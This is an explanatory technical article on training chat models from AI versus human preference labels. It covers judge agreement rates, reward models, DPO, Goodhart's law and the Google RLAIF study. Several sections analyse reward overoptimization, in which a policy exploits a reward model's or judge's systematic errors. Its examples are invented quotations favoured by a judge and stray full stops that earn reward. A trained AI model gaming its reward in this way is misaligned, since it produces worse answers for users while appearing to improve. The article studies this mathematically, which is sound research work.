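# Agreement with human labels and the quality of models trained on AI feedback

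## How AI labels train a model, and two ways to score them

Companies train chat assistants partly on comparisons, in which a person or a language model reads two answers to the same prompt and records which is better. When people make the comparisons, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model, called the judge, makes them at a small fraction of the price. Developers usually vet a judge by its agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which it picks the same answer as a person did. But the agreement rate can be a poor guide to the quality of the trained model, which is what developers ultimately care about.

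In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2024) trained two chat models from the same starting point, one on human labels and one on labels from the company's PaLM 2 model. They first used each set of labels to train a reward model, a network that scores answers. On held-out human comparisons of helpful dialogue, the reward model trained on human labels matched the person's preference 76.0% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 67.8%. Despite this eight-point gap, human raters comparing answers from the two finished chat models chose the AI-trained one 52% of the time, which is statistically a tie.

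### From two answers to a trained policy

The language model being trained is called the policy. It assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. One of Lee and colleagues' examples illustrates the whole procedure. The prompt is a Reddit post that the policy has to summarize. The writer adopted kittens that had caught a parasite in the agency's foster home, and asks whether the agency owes a refund of the adoption fee, given that it had disclaimed liability for vet bills.

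Training starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate good example answers, here summaries of posts. This already produces a usable summarizer. Developers go further because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

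The developer samples two answers to the same prompt, often from the SFT policy. One summary of the kitten post mentions the disclaimer and the question about the fee, and names the parasite as Giardia, which Lee and colleagues class as a hallucination. The other is two sentences long and mentions only that the kittens have a parasite and that the owner wants to know about reimbursement.

The pair needs a preference label, a record of which answer is better. A human annotator reads both and chooses. An AI judge receives instructions, the post and the two summaries numbered 1 and 2, and the developer reads off the probabilities that its next token is "1" or "2". Judges tend to favour one position, so Lee and colleagues ran every pair twice, with the order swapped, and averaged the results. The smallest PaLM 2 model chose the same position both times on 56% of pairs. The team also had the judge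 write out its reasoning first, and the way that reasoning was generated could change the label. For the post about kittens, when the judge generated its most probable reasoning, it called the fuller summary accurate and picked it, without flagging the Giardia. When they sampled the reasoning more randomly, the judge attributed the Giardia to the short summary and picked that one.

The reward model comes next. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, is that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

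$$\Pr(\text{preferred answer wins}) = \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta = r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score, $y_w$ the preferred answer, $y_l$ the other and $\Delta$ the gap between their scores. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, which means minimizing

$$L = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(\Delta)\big]$$

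Suppose the reward model scores the fuller summary 1.2 and the short one 0.2. The gap of 1 corresponds to a 73% chance that the fuller one is preferred. The loss is 0.31 if the label favors the fuller summary. If it favors the short one, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes the scores towards each other. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the loss, because it depends only on the gap.

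A judge's label can also be soft, say 0.6 for one answer and 0.4 for the other. Lee and colleagues fitted their reward model to these probabilities, so a 60–40 label pulls the gap between the two answers' scores towards $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$. The reward model therefore learns something about how sure the judge was, which an agreement rate does not measure.

Last comes the reinforcement learning. The policy writes answers to fresh samples of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. Liu and colleagues give the standard objective as

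$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

where $\rho$ is the distribution of prompts and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is usually the SFT policy. The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the trained policy has moved from that starting point, and $\tau$ sets the price of moving. Without the penalty the policy can wander into text that scores well and reads badly, a failure known as overoptimization. The penalty does not remove every oddity. Lee and colleagues' trained summarizers often ended with stray full stops and spaces, possibly because the reward model scored them well, and the team stripped these out before raters saw the summaries.

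The objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\tau\big)$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It follows that a score gap of $\Delta$ between two answers multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\Delta/\tau}$. Lee and colleagues weighted the reward by 0.95 and the penalty by 0.05, which amounts to $\tau \approx 0.053$. At that setting a gap of 0.1, hardly enough to register in the Bradley–Terry loss, would multiply the odds nearly sevenfold. Real training only approximates the optimum. Still, the formula explains why small errors in a reward model matter more after training than they did on the page of labels: optimization magnifies score differences, whether or not a person would see any difference in quality.

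### Two shortcuts

Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model. Solving the last formula for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when Bradley–Terry takes the difference. What remains is a loss on the policy itself, with $\beta$ the conventional name for $\tau$:

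$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

If the label favours the fuller kitten summary, the loss falls as the policy raises that summary's probability, relative to its starting value, more than the short summary's. Basic DPO trains on a fixed set of labelled pairs and does not score the answers the policy would write during training.

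The other shortcut keeps the reinforcement learning and puts the judge where the reward model was. In the version that Lee and colleagues call direct-RLAIF, the judge rates each new answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is its average rating weighted by probability,

$$s(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$$

rescaled to run from −1 to 1. A judge that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives 7.5 before rescaling. The motive is staleness. An ordinary reward model learns from answers that the initial policy wrote, and as training moves the policy, the reward model has to score text less and less like anything in its training data. An off-the-shelf judge has no such training set to fall out of date, though it costs a call to a large model for every answer.

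### Agreement rate and win rate

Take $D$ answer pairs that people have already labelled. For pair $i$, let $p_i^H$ be the human choice and $P^{AI}_{i,j}$ the probability that the judge gives to answer $j$. The agreement rate is

$$z = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} \mathbb{1}\Big[\arg\max_j P^{AI}_{i,j} = p_i^H\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A 51–49 verdict and a 99–1 verdict count the same. Reward-model accuracy is the same calculation with scores in place of verdicts: the share of held-out labelled pairs on which $r(x,y_w) > r(x,y_l)$. According to Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, it often tops out between 60% and 75% in practice, so neither of the Google reward models was unusually weak.

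The win rate compares two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x),\;y'\sim\pi'(\cdot\mid x)}\, P(y \succ y' \mid x)\Big]$$

In practice, both policies answer the same few hundred or few thousand prompts, and raters choose between the two answers to each prompt. The win rate is the percentage of times they choose $\pi$'s answer, so 50% means the policies are tied.

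The win rate depends on the trained policy, but agreement does not, because it is measured on a fixed set of answers that earlier models wrote. For summarization, Lee and colleagues used pairs of summaries that OpenAI had published in 2020, often written by two different models, and kept only pairs on which the human annotator had been confident. That filter removes the close calls, where a judge would be most likely to disagree with a person. Late in training, a policy mostly produces answers unlike the old ones, either better or strange in new ways. Liu and colleagues describe this as a problem of distributions, since accurate prediction on the answers behind the labels does not guarantee accurate prediction on the answers that the optimized policy produces.

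In the Google study, the held-out labels used to measure reward-model accuracy came from the same annotation effort as the labels that trained the human-feedback reward model. Lee and colleagues thought it natural that this model scored higher on them. Some of its eight-point lead may therefore come from fitting those annotators' preferences, which would not necessarily help a policy satisfy other raters. The win rate is closer to what a developer cares about, but it is slow and expensive to collect, and raters have biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

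### Objective mismatch

Reinforcement learning researchers had met a version of this problem before it arose with language models. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a dynamics model, which predicts how its surroundings will respond to an action, and uses those predictions to plan. Engineers train the dynamics model to predict accurately and hope that this leads to good control. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They collected 1,000 dynamics models for cartpole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, and plotted each model's predictive accuracy against the reward its controller earned. More accurate models tended to earn more reward when accuracy was measured on data from expert runs, but the researchers found no clear trend when it was measured on data spread over all the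 states the cart and pole could be in.

They then deliberately searched for an accurate model that controlled badly. They started from a model whose controller earned a reward of 176 and adjusted its last layer, about 1% of the parameters, to lower the reward while penalizing any drop in accuracy. The reward fell to 98 while accuracy rose slightly. The altered model's plans looked much like the original's except at one moment in the run, where a small change in prediction had a large effect on control. This search proves that accurate but harmful models exist, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary training produces them. The 1,000 ordinary models are better evidence of that, and among them accuracy did not reliably predict reward.

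A model's accuracy can overstate or understate how useful it is to an agent. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, observe that an agent may seek out the few states where an accurate model is wrong, or may act in ways that never expose an inaccurate model's errors. Accuracy still has value. The survey *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) calls the relationship between model accuracy and agent performance highly nuanced, and notes that learning to predict single steps is theoretically optimal from a Bayesian standpoint.

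Lambert and Calandra applied the idea to RLHF. Developers train a reward model to classify preferences correctly, optimize a policy against it, and evaluate the policy by some third measure. Nothing in the mathematics links the three. DPO merges the reward model and the policy into one network, which in their view reduces the problem but introduces new mismatches. In cartpole, the simulator computes the true reward, so anyone can see when an accurate model controls badly, but a chat model's developer has only more judgments to check against. In *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, Lambert calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". A judge's agreement rate is one step more indirect, because the judge's labels train a reward model, which then trains the policy.

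### AI feedback in training in 2025–26

*Constitutional AI* (2022), from Anthropic, introduced training on AI preference labels. A model compared answers against a written list of principles, and no human labels marked which outputs were harmful. Anthropic still partly uses this method. When it published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026, it said that Claude uses the document to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. People also still take part, and the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 lists preference selection among the jobs of Anthropic's paid crowd workers.

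Much of post-training now uses no preferences, because a program can check whether code passes its tests or a sum is correct. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its post-training gains to better data and environments, built around tasks with verifiable answers. The training itself followed an ordinary sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation. Developers use judges for tasks that no program can check, and increasingly give them explicit criteria to score against. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites Kimi K2, a 2025 Chinese model whose developers used such criteria both to make training data and to optimize the policy.

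DeepSeek has gone furthest in merging the judge with the policy. For tasks that are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) replaces the conventional reward model with the policy itself, which grades answers against rubrics using only a small set of human annotations. Reinforcement learning trains the policy to grade as well as to answer, so an agreement rate measured at the start of a run would describe the judge only as it was before training changed it.

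## Why judges with the same agreement rate can train different models

An agreement rate measures how often a judge errs, but not which answers its errors favour. Random errors mostly cancel out in training, but when errors always favour the same kind of answer, optimization pushes the policy towards that kind of answer. A judge that is right on 75% of pairs can therefore train a better policy than one that is right on 90%, if the first judge's errors are random and the second's all favour the same kind of answer.

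### Random errors

Let $p$ be the probability that a correct label favours answer A over answer B, and suppose that the judge flips each label with probability $e$, whatever the two answers contain. A recorded label favours A if the correct label did and the judge left it alone, or if the correct label favoured B and the judge flipped it:

$$p' = (1-e)\,p + e\,(1-p) = (1-2e)\,p + e$$

Subtracting one half from both sides gives $p' - \tfrac12 = (1-2e)(p - \tfrac12)$. As long as $e$ is below one half, the flips move preferences towards 50% but never past it, so the preferred response in each pair stays the same. With $e = 0.25$, meaning a quarter of the labels are flipped, a 100% preference becomes 75%, a 90% preference becomes 70%, and a 70% preference becomes 60%.

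The flips also preserve the ranking of a whole set of answers. If each answer to a prompt is compared with every other equally often, the same formula applies to its overall share of wins, so the answer that won most before the flips still wins most after them. With enough labels, a judge that is right 75% of the time leads to the same best answer as a perfect judge.

With limited data there is a price. Suppose a developer wants the majority of labels on a pair to stand two standard errors clear of a tie. A 70% preference needs about 21 labels, and the 60% preference that remains after the flips needs about 96. As a rule the number of labels grows as $1/(1-2e)^2$, which is a factor of 4 at $e = 0.25$ and 25 at $e = 0.4$. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach the same factor for a trained policy. They bound the reward it loses, compared with the best possible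 policy, by a quantity of order

$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of labels. The proof assumes that flips are independent of the answers, that the developer knows $e$, that the policy has a simple log-linear form, and that the SFT policy's answers cover the relevant features well.

The bound also applies to a corrected version of DPO. Ordinary DPO fits log-odds, and flips shrink large log-odds much more than small ones. At $e = 0.25$ a score gap of 0.85 falls to 0.41, but a gap of 4.6 falls to 1.07. Chowdhury and colleagues remove this distortion with the loss

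$$\hat L = \frac{(1-e)\,L(y_w,y_l) - e\,L(y_l,y_w)}{1-2e}$$

In the kitten example, a score gap of 1 gave a loss of 0.31 if the label favoured the fuller summary and 1.31 if it favoured the short one. The corrected losses are −0.19 and 1.81. If the fuller summary is the right choice, the label favours it 75% of the time and the short one 25%, so the corrected loss averages 0.31, the same as with no flipped labels. In their experiments on film reviews and on Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness data, ordinary DPO got markedly worse under heavy noise, and the corrected version deteriorated less.

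The number of labels a developer needs also depends on how clearly the model's internal representations separate good answers from bad ones. In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse DPO and related methods with labels flipped at random, and also with labels that become less reliable as the two answers get closer in quality, which is probably more like a real judge. In both cases they prove that the error on new pairs stays near zero for flip rates $e$ up to almost one half. They assume plenty of labels, a limited number of training steps, and representations of the preferred and rejected cases that form tight, well-separated clusters. Where the clusters overlap, the number of labels again has to grow at least as fast as $1/(1-2e)^2$.

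They then trained Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of statements, flipping between 0 and 50% of the labels. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates on the set whose two classes were 18.3 apart in the model's representations than on the set whose classes were 5.1 apart. This is evidence that training can recover the right preferences from bad labels, but it doesn't show that the resulting policy writes good answers.

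Reward models also seem to tolerate random label errors. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with 25% of its labels randomly corrupted scored 80.4% on RewardBench and 65.5% on RM-Bench, two standard tests of reward-model accuracy. These scores were close to those with clean labels. Corrupting every label brought the scores to roughly chance, which suggests that each corrupted label was drawn at random. Some of those labels would still be correct, so 25% corruption is probably milder than $e = 0.25$. Accuracy fell most on hard chat prompts and on reasoning.

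Even some biases have the same effect as random error. A judge that favours the first answer it reads might err on 10% of pairs when the better answer comes first and on 40% when it comes second. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves that if the developer shuffles the order of the answers, training on these labels is equivalent to training on labels flipped at the average rate, 25%. The policy cannot exploit the bias because an answer's position is then unrelated to its content.

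### Errors that follow a feature of the answer

Now suppose that 5% of the policy's answers have a flaw, such as an invented quotation, and that the judge always prefers an answer with the flaw to one without it, while people always prefer the reverse. The judge agrees with people on all other comparisons. Exactly one of the two answers has the flaw in $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 9.5\%$ of pairs, so the judge's agreement rate is 90.5%.

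The simplest way to optimize against a judge or reward model is best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates $n$ answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. This judge gives a flawed answer the highest score whenever the $n$ answers include one, so the chance of keeping a flawed answer is $1 - 0.95^n$, which is 56% at $n = 16$ and 96% at $n = 64$.

The judge that flips a quarter of its labels at random has only 75% agreement, but given enough labels, it trains a reward model that ranks answers as people do. Best-of-64 against that reward model picks a flawed answer only if all 64 are flawed, so this judge gives a good policy, whereas the judge with 90.5% agreement gives a terrible one. The random judge does depend on the reward model averaging over many labels. If it chose among 16 answers by a knockout tournament with one verdict per match, the best answer would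 survive all four rounds only $0.75^4 = 32\%$ of the time.

Making the flaw rarer raises the agreement rate and delays the failure without preventing it:

| Share of answers with the flaw | Agreement rate | Flawed picks, n = 16 | Flawed picks, n = 64 | Flawed picks, n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.5% | 56% | 96% | about 100% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 15% | 47% | about 100% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% | 64% |

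A sample of 1,024 is very large for a chat product, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) took $n$ up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning can apply similar optimization pressure. With the penalty used in Lee and colleagues' Google study ($\tau \approx 0.053$), a flaw that starts in 5% of answers and earns 0.25 extra reward would appear in about six out of seven answers at the optimum, other things being equal.

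If the developer evaluates the new policy with the same judge, the failure looks like an improvement. When one scorer both picks the best of $n$ samples and compares it with a single sample, the best-of-$n$ choice wins $n/(n+1)$ of the time. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) uses this result to show how win rate and true quality can diverge. At $n = 64$, the judge would give the new policy a 98% win rate over the original, even though people would prefer the original at least 91% of the time.

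Measuring agreement again on the optimized policy's own answers is a better check, but it can also mislead. On pairs of best-of-16 answers, the agreement rate would drop to 51%, which would be easy to notice. On pairs of best-of-64 answers, it would return to 93%, because nearly every pair would consist of two flawed answers, and the judge and people agree about which of two flawed answers is better.

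The example is deliberately extreme. If the judge only mildly preferred answers with invented quotations, an excellent honest answer could still beat a mediocre one that contained them, and the flaw would spread more slowly.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Both examples treat the human label as the truth, but it is usually one person's choice, and people disagree. Liu and colleagues describe human feedback as noisy, subjective and varied across annotators.

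Suppose each rater matches the majority view on 75% of pairs. A judge that always gives the majority view then scores 75% against single labels, and no judge has a higher expected score. A judge that perfectly imitates a randomly chosen rater scores $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$, because it agrees with another rater only when both match the majority or both depart from it.

More generally, let $m$ be the share of pairs on which the judge gives the majority view. If its departures from the majority are unrelated to the raters', its expected agreement rate is

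$$a = 0.75\,m + 0.25\,(1-m) = 0.25 + 0.5\,m$$

The formula for random flips applies again, with $e = 0.25$, but the errors are now in the human labels used to score the judge. A judge with 70% agreement matches the majority on 90% of pairs, and one with 65% agreement matches it on 80%, so the errors halve the measured difference between the two judges. Agreement also understates a good judge's value as a source of training data, since labels that always follow the majority are cleaner than the human labels they are scored against.

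The 62.5% figure depends on dissent being spread evenly across pairs. If people were unanimous on half of the pairs and split 50-50 on the rest, two random raters would agree 75% of the time, and the ceiling would still be 75%. So a developer who knows only that two raters agree on 62.5% of pairs needs several labels for the same pair to find out where the ceiling lies between 62.5% and 75%.

Human disagreement also makes a bad judge harder to detect. Suppose people unanimously reject invented quotations, but on other pairs a human label matches the majority view only 75% of the time. The judge that favors invented quotations is wrong on 9.5% of pairs and follows the majority on the rest, so its agreement rate is $0.905 \times 0.75$, or 68%. A judge that reverses the majority view at random on 17% of pairs also scores 68%. With enough labels, the judge with random errors trains a policy that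 people like, while the one that favors invented quotations trains a policy that invents them.

### Selecting on a noisy score

These failures are instances of Goodhart's law, the adage that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms. The mildest is regressional Goodhart, in which selecting on an imperfect measure selects partly for the goal and partly for the gap between the measure and the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates won't be as exceptional at basketball as they are in height.

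For a reward model, let $X$ be an answer's true quality and $Z$ an error in its score that is independent of $X$, so that the score is $X + Z$. Gao and colleagues show that among answers with score $s$ the expected quality is

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(s - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

The formula is exact if $X$ and $Z$ are both normally distributed, and approximate if $Z$ instead stays within a narrow range. Errors from flipped labels average out as more labels are collected, but $Z$ is the error that remains in the finished score, and scoring the same answer again does not remove it.

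For normal distributions, a standard result says that the score ranks a random pair correctly with probability $\tfrac12 + \tfrac{1}{\pi}\arcsin\sqrt{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the fraction on the right of the formula. An accuracy of 75% means $\lambda = \tfrac12$, so half of a high-scoring answer's lead over the average reflects real quality. Picking the best of 16 answers raises quality by 1.77 standard deviations with a perfect scorer and by 1.25 with the 75% scorer. The 75% scorer's gain keeps growing with the number of answers $n$.

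If reward models behaved like this, developers could rely on accuracy, because any two scorers with the same accuracy would give the same expected quality at every $n$. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) derives the same relationship and finds reward models that depart from it. Gao and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as true quality and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. As they optimized against the smaller models, true quality rose and then fell, which the formula rules out. The large model labelled every pair by its own scores, without random flips, so noisy labels can't explain the fall.

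One explanation is extremal Goodhart, in which a measure tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a straight line fitted to a curve. The line fits well where the data lie, but selection moves to the region where the curve bends away from it. Similarly, a judge that overrates answers with invented quotations ranks ordinary answers almost perfectly, but the answers it scores highest almost always contain invented quotations.

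How badly selection can go wrong depends on how large the judge's errors can get and which answers they affect. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure can become useless for the goal or even harmful to it.

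In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether the KL penalty in RLHF stops a policy from exploiting errors in the reward. If the error is independent of true quality, both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty leads to arbitrarily high quality. If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high reward while staying arbitrarily close to the original model and gaining no quality. It can do this by changing very few answers. Suppose the original model's average score is 0 and its scores exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$. If a policy gives a total probability of 0.1% to answers that score above 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by about 1 or more. Its KL divergence from the original model is only about 0.006.

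They found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were roughly normally distributed. This is reassuring about tails, but they think independence probably fails in practice.

Even a light-tailed error can make training go wrong if it is not independent of the goal. In the invented-quotation example, the error is bounded, but the policy still goes wrong because the error occurs on bad answers. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study two cases without assuming independence. In the first, the goal and the error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error. Selection then always raises the goal, even if the two are correlated. In the second, the error is heavy-tailed and its largest values tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected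 goal then shrinks towards zero in proportion to $1/m^{b-1}$, where $m$ is the cutoff for selection and $b$ describes the tail. With $b = 3$, doubling the cutoff divides the expected goal by four. Oddly, a lighter tail (a larger $b$) makes the decline faster in this construction. They chose the dependence to make the mathematics tractable, so they have proved that such cases exist but not shown how common they are.

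### Small average error and large regret

These results suggest that a reward model could be nearly right on average and still lead to a bad policy. Fluri and colleagues make the same point in the subtitle of a 2024 paper, "low training error does not guarantee low regret". Regret is how much less true reward a policy gets than a good alternative policy.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a size on the regret for best-of-n. They measure the reward model's error as $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between its score and the true reward over answers from the starting policy. Ignoring constants, and provided that $n$ is large enough, the regret is at most

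$$R\,\frac{C\,\log(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

where $R$ is the largest possible reward and $C$ measures how rarely the starting policy produces the answers that the alternative policy favours. The first term falls with $n$, because a bigger sample is more likely to contain an excellent answer. The second rises, because best-of-n can make any given answer up to $n$ times as likely as it was, including answers that the reward model badly overrates.

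Suppose the reward model overrates 1% of answers by a full point, enough to make them win, and scores everything else correctly. Then $\varepsilon^2$ is only 0.01. At $n = 64$, the second term allows an average error of up to 0.8 in the score of the chosen answer. The actual average error would be 0.47, because an overrated answer would win 47% of the time.

A tighter proof could not remove the second term in general, because Huang and colleagues construct cases in which the regret grows like $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, up to logarithmic factors. These are worst cases, and the theory assumes that rewards are bounded and that $\varepsilon^2$ is measured on the starting policy's answers to the prompt in question. When they used an open reward model to choose answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as $n$ increased, as the theory predicts.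 They propose a rule that limits how far selection can raise the probability of rare answers. With this rule, performance stayed roughly level as $n$ increased.

A developer could in principle tune $n$ to balance the two terms, but the best value depends on $\varepsilon$ and $C$, and the developer can't determine either from an agreement rate.

### Rewards that barely separate the answers

A reward model can also rank every pair correctly and still train a policy badly, because reinforcement learning depends on the size of the differences between scores as well as their order. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through the reward variance,

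$$\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]$$

which is large if the reward model gives clearly different scores to answers that the current policy is likely to write.

In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number, a logit, for each possible answer. If we ignore the KL penalty, each training step changes the logit of answer $y$ in proportion to $\pi(y \mid x)\,(r(x,y) - \bar r)$, where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. Answers that score above average become more likely. If all the likely answers score about the same, the logits hardly change.

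For example, two reward models might score three answers that the model being trained is equally likely to give. From worst to best, the first reward model scores the answers 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, ranking them perfectly. The second scores them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.9, reversing the two worst. The first training update pushes 47 times more strongly towards the best answer under the second reward model, even though that model ranks only two of the three pairs correctly.

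Razin and colleagues prove a general version. When a language model is trained by policy gradient, the usual family of methods in RLHF, raising the expected reward by a fixed amount takes time at least of order $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average reward variance at the start of training. Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this minimum time ten times longer. The bound applies to both the true reward and the reward model's reward. It assumes very small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates gradients from samples. It also omits factors that depend on the network, the length of the answers and the KL penalty.

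They prove two further results for the simple policy with one logit per answer. First, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward, and an almost completely inaccurate one that raises it quickly. The inaccurate one gives a high score to a single good answer and ranks nearly everything else wrongly. Second, which of two reward models is better can depend on the policy, because a reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers and almost identical scores to another's. These results show what is possible, and neither implies that accurate reward models tend to train policies poorly.

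They tested whether the effect matters with real language models. They treated an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the truth and trained five others on its preference labels. The five differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy's own answers. The rest came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers. A sixth reward model was a copy of ArmoRM with its scores squeezed together without changing their ranking. They put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train Pythia-2.8B, a small open model.

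| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Squeezed copy of the true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

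The squeezed copy raised the true reward significantly more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the imperfect reward models did better than the true reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback answers. An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

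The negative correlations deserve some caution because they come from only six reward models, the five trained ones and the squeezed copy. The researchers built the copy to be accurate and slow, and they note that the sign can change with the choice of models. The advantage of high variance is also limited to the early part of training. In longer runs with the imperfect reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, which is another case of overoptimization. Developers often stop after a few epochs, though, so the early part may still matter most.

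Multiplying all the scores by a constant raises their variance, but in preliminary tests it did not change the pattern. This is probably because training estimates the gradient from a few sampled answers, and scaling the rewards also amplifies the noise in that estimate. Best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so their variance does not matter and a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice. One reward model can therefore be better than another for reinforcement learning but worse for best-of-n.

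A second set of experiments used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama policies, and the reward model that produced the largest true gain varied by policy. RM-Gemma-2B, the least accurate of the four on RewardBench with a score of 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. Policies trained with it gained the most on the reward used for training, but their true reward did not rise to match.

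## Models trained on AI preferences compared with models trained on human preferences

Theory alone can't settle whether a real judge's errors are mostly random or systematic. The most direct test is to train two policies that differ only in who labelled the answer pairs, then ask people which policy they prefer. Lee and colleagues ran this test on three tasks. On one of them, helpful dialogue, the policies nearly tied despite an eight-point gap in reward-model accuracy.

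### Google's comparison on three tasks

The other tasks were summarizing Reddit posts and harmless dialogue, in which users often ask for things that an assistant should decline. For each task, Lee and colleagues had PaLM 2 Large label pairs of answers that people had already labelled. The 92,000 pairs of summaries came from OpenAI, and the pairs of replies, over 40,000 for each kind of dialogue, came from Anthropic. The policies and reward models were all versions of PaLM 2 Extra-Small, which is much smaller than PaLM 2 Large.

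For summaries and helpful dialogue, raters ranked the answers of the finished policies. The figures in brackets correct for length.

| Measure | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model accuracy, human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% |
| Reward-model accuracy, AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% |
| Human-label policy against SFT | 73% (61%) | 64% (61%) |
| AI-label policy against SFT | 71% (59%) | 63% (61%) |
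| AI-label policy against human-label policy | 50% (47%) | 52% (50%) |

On both tasks, human labels produced the more accurate reward model, but neither set of labels produced a policy that people clearly preferred.

A tie in this study rules out a large difference but not a small one. Lee and colleagues report a p-value of 0.07 for the difference between win rates of 68% and 71%, which implies roughly 1,500 ratings per comparison. With that many ratings, a win rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. The true margin is larger because three people ranked each set of answers and tended to agree with one another.

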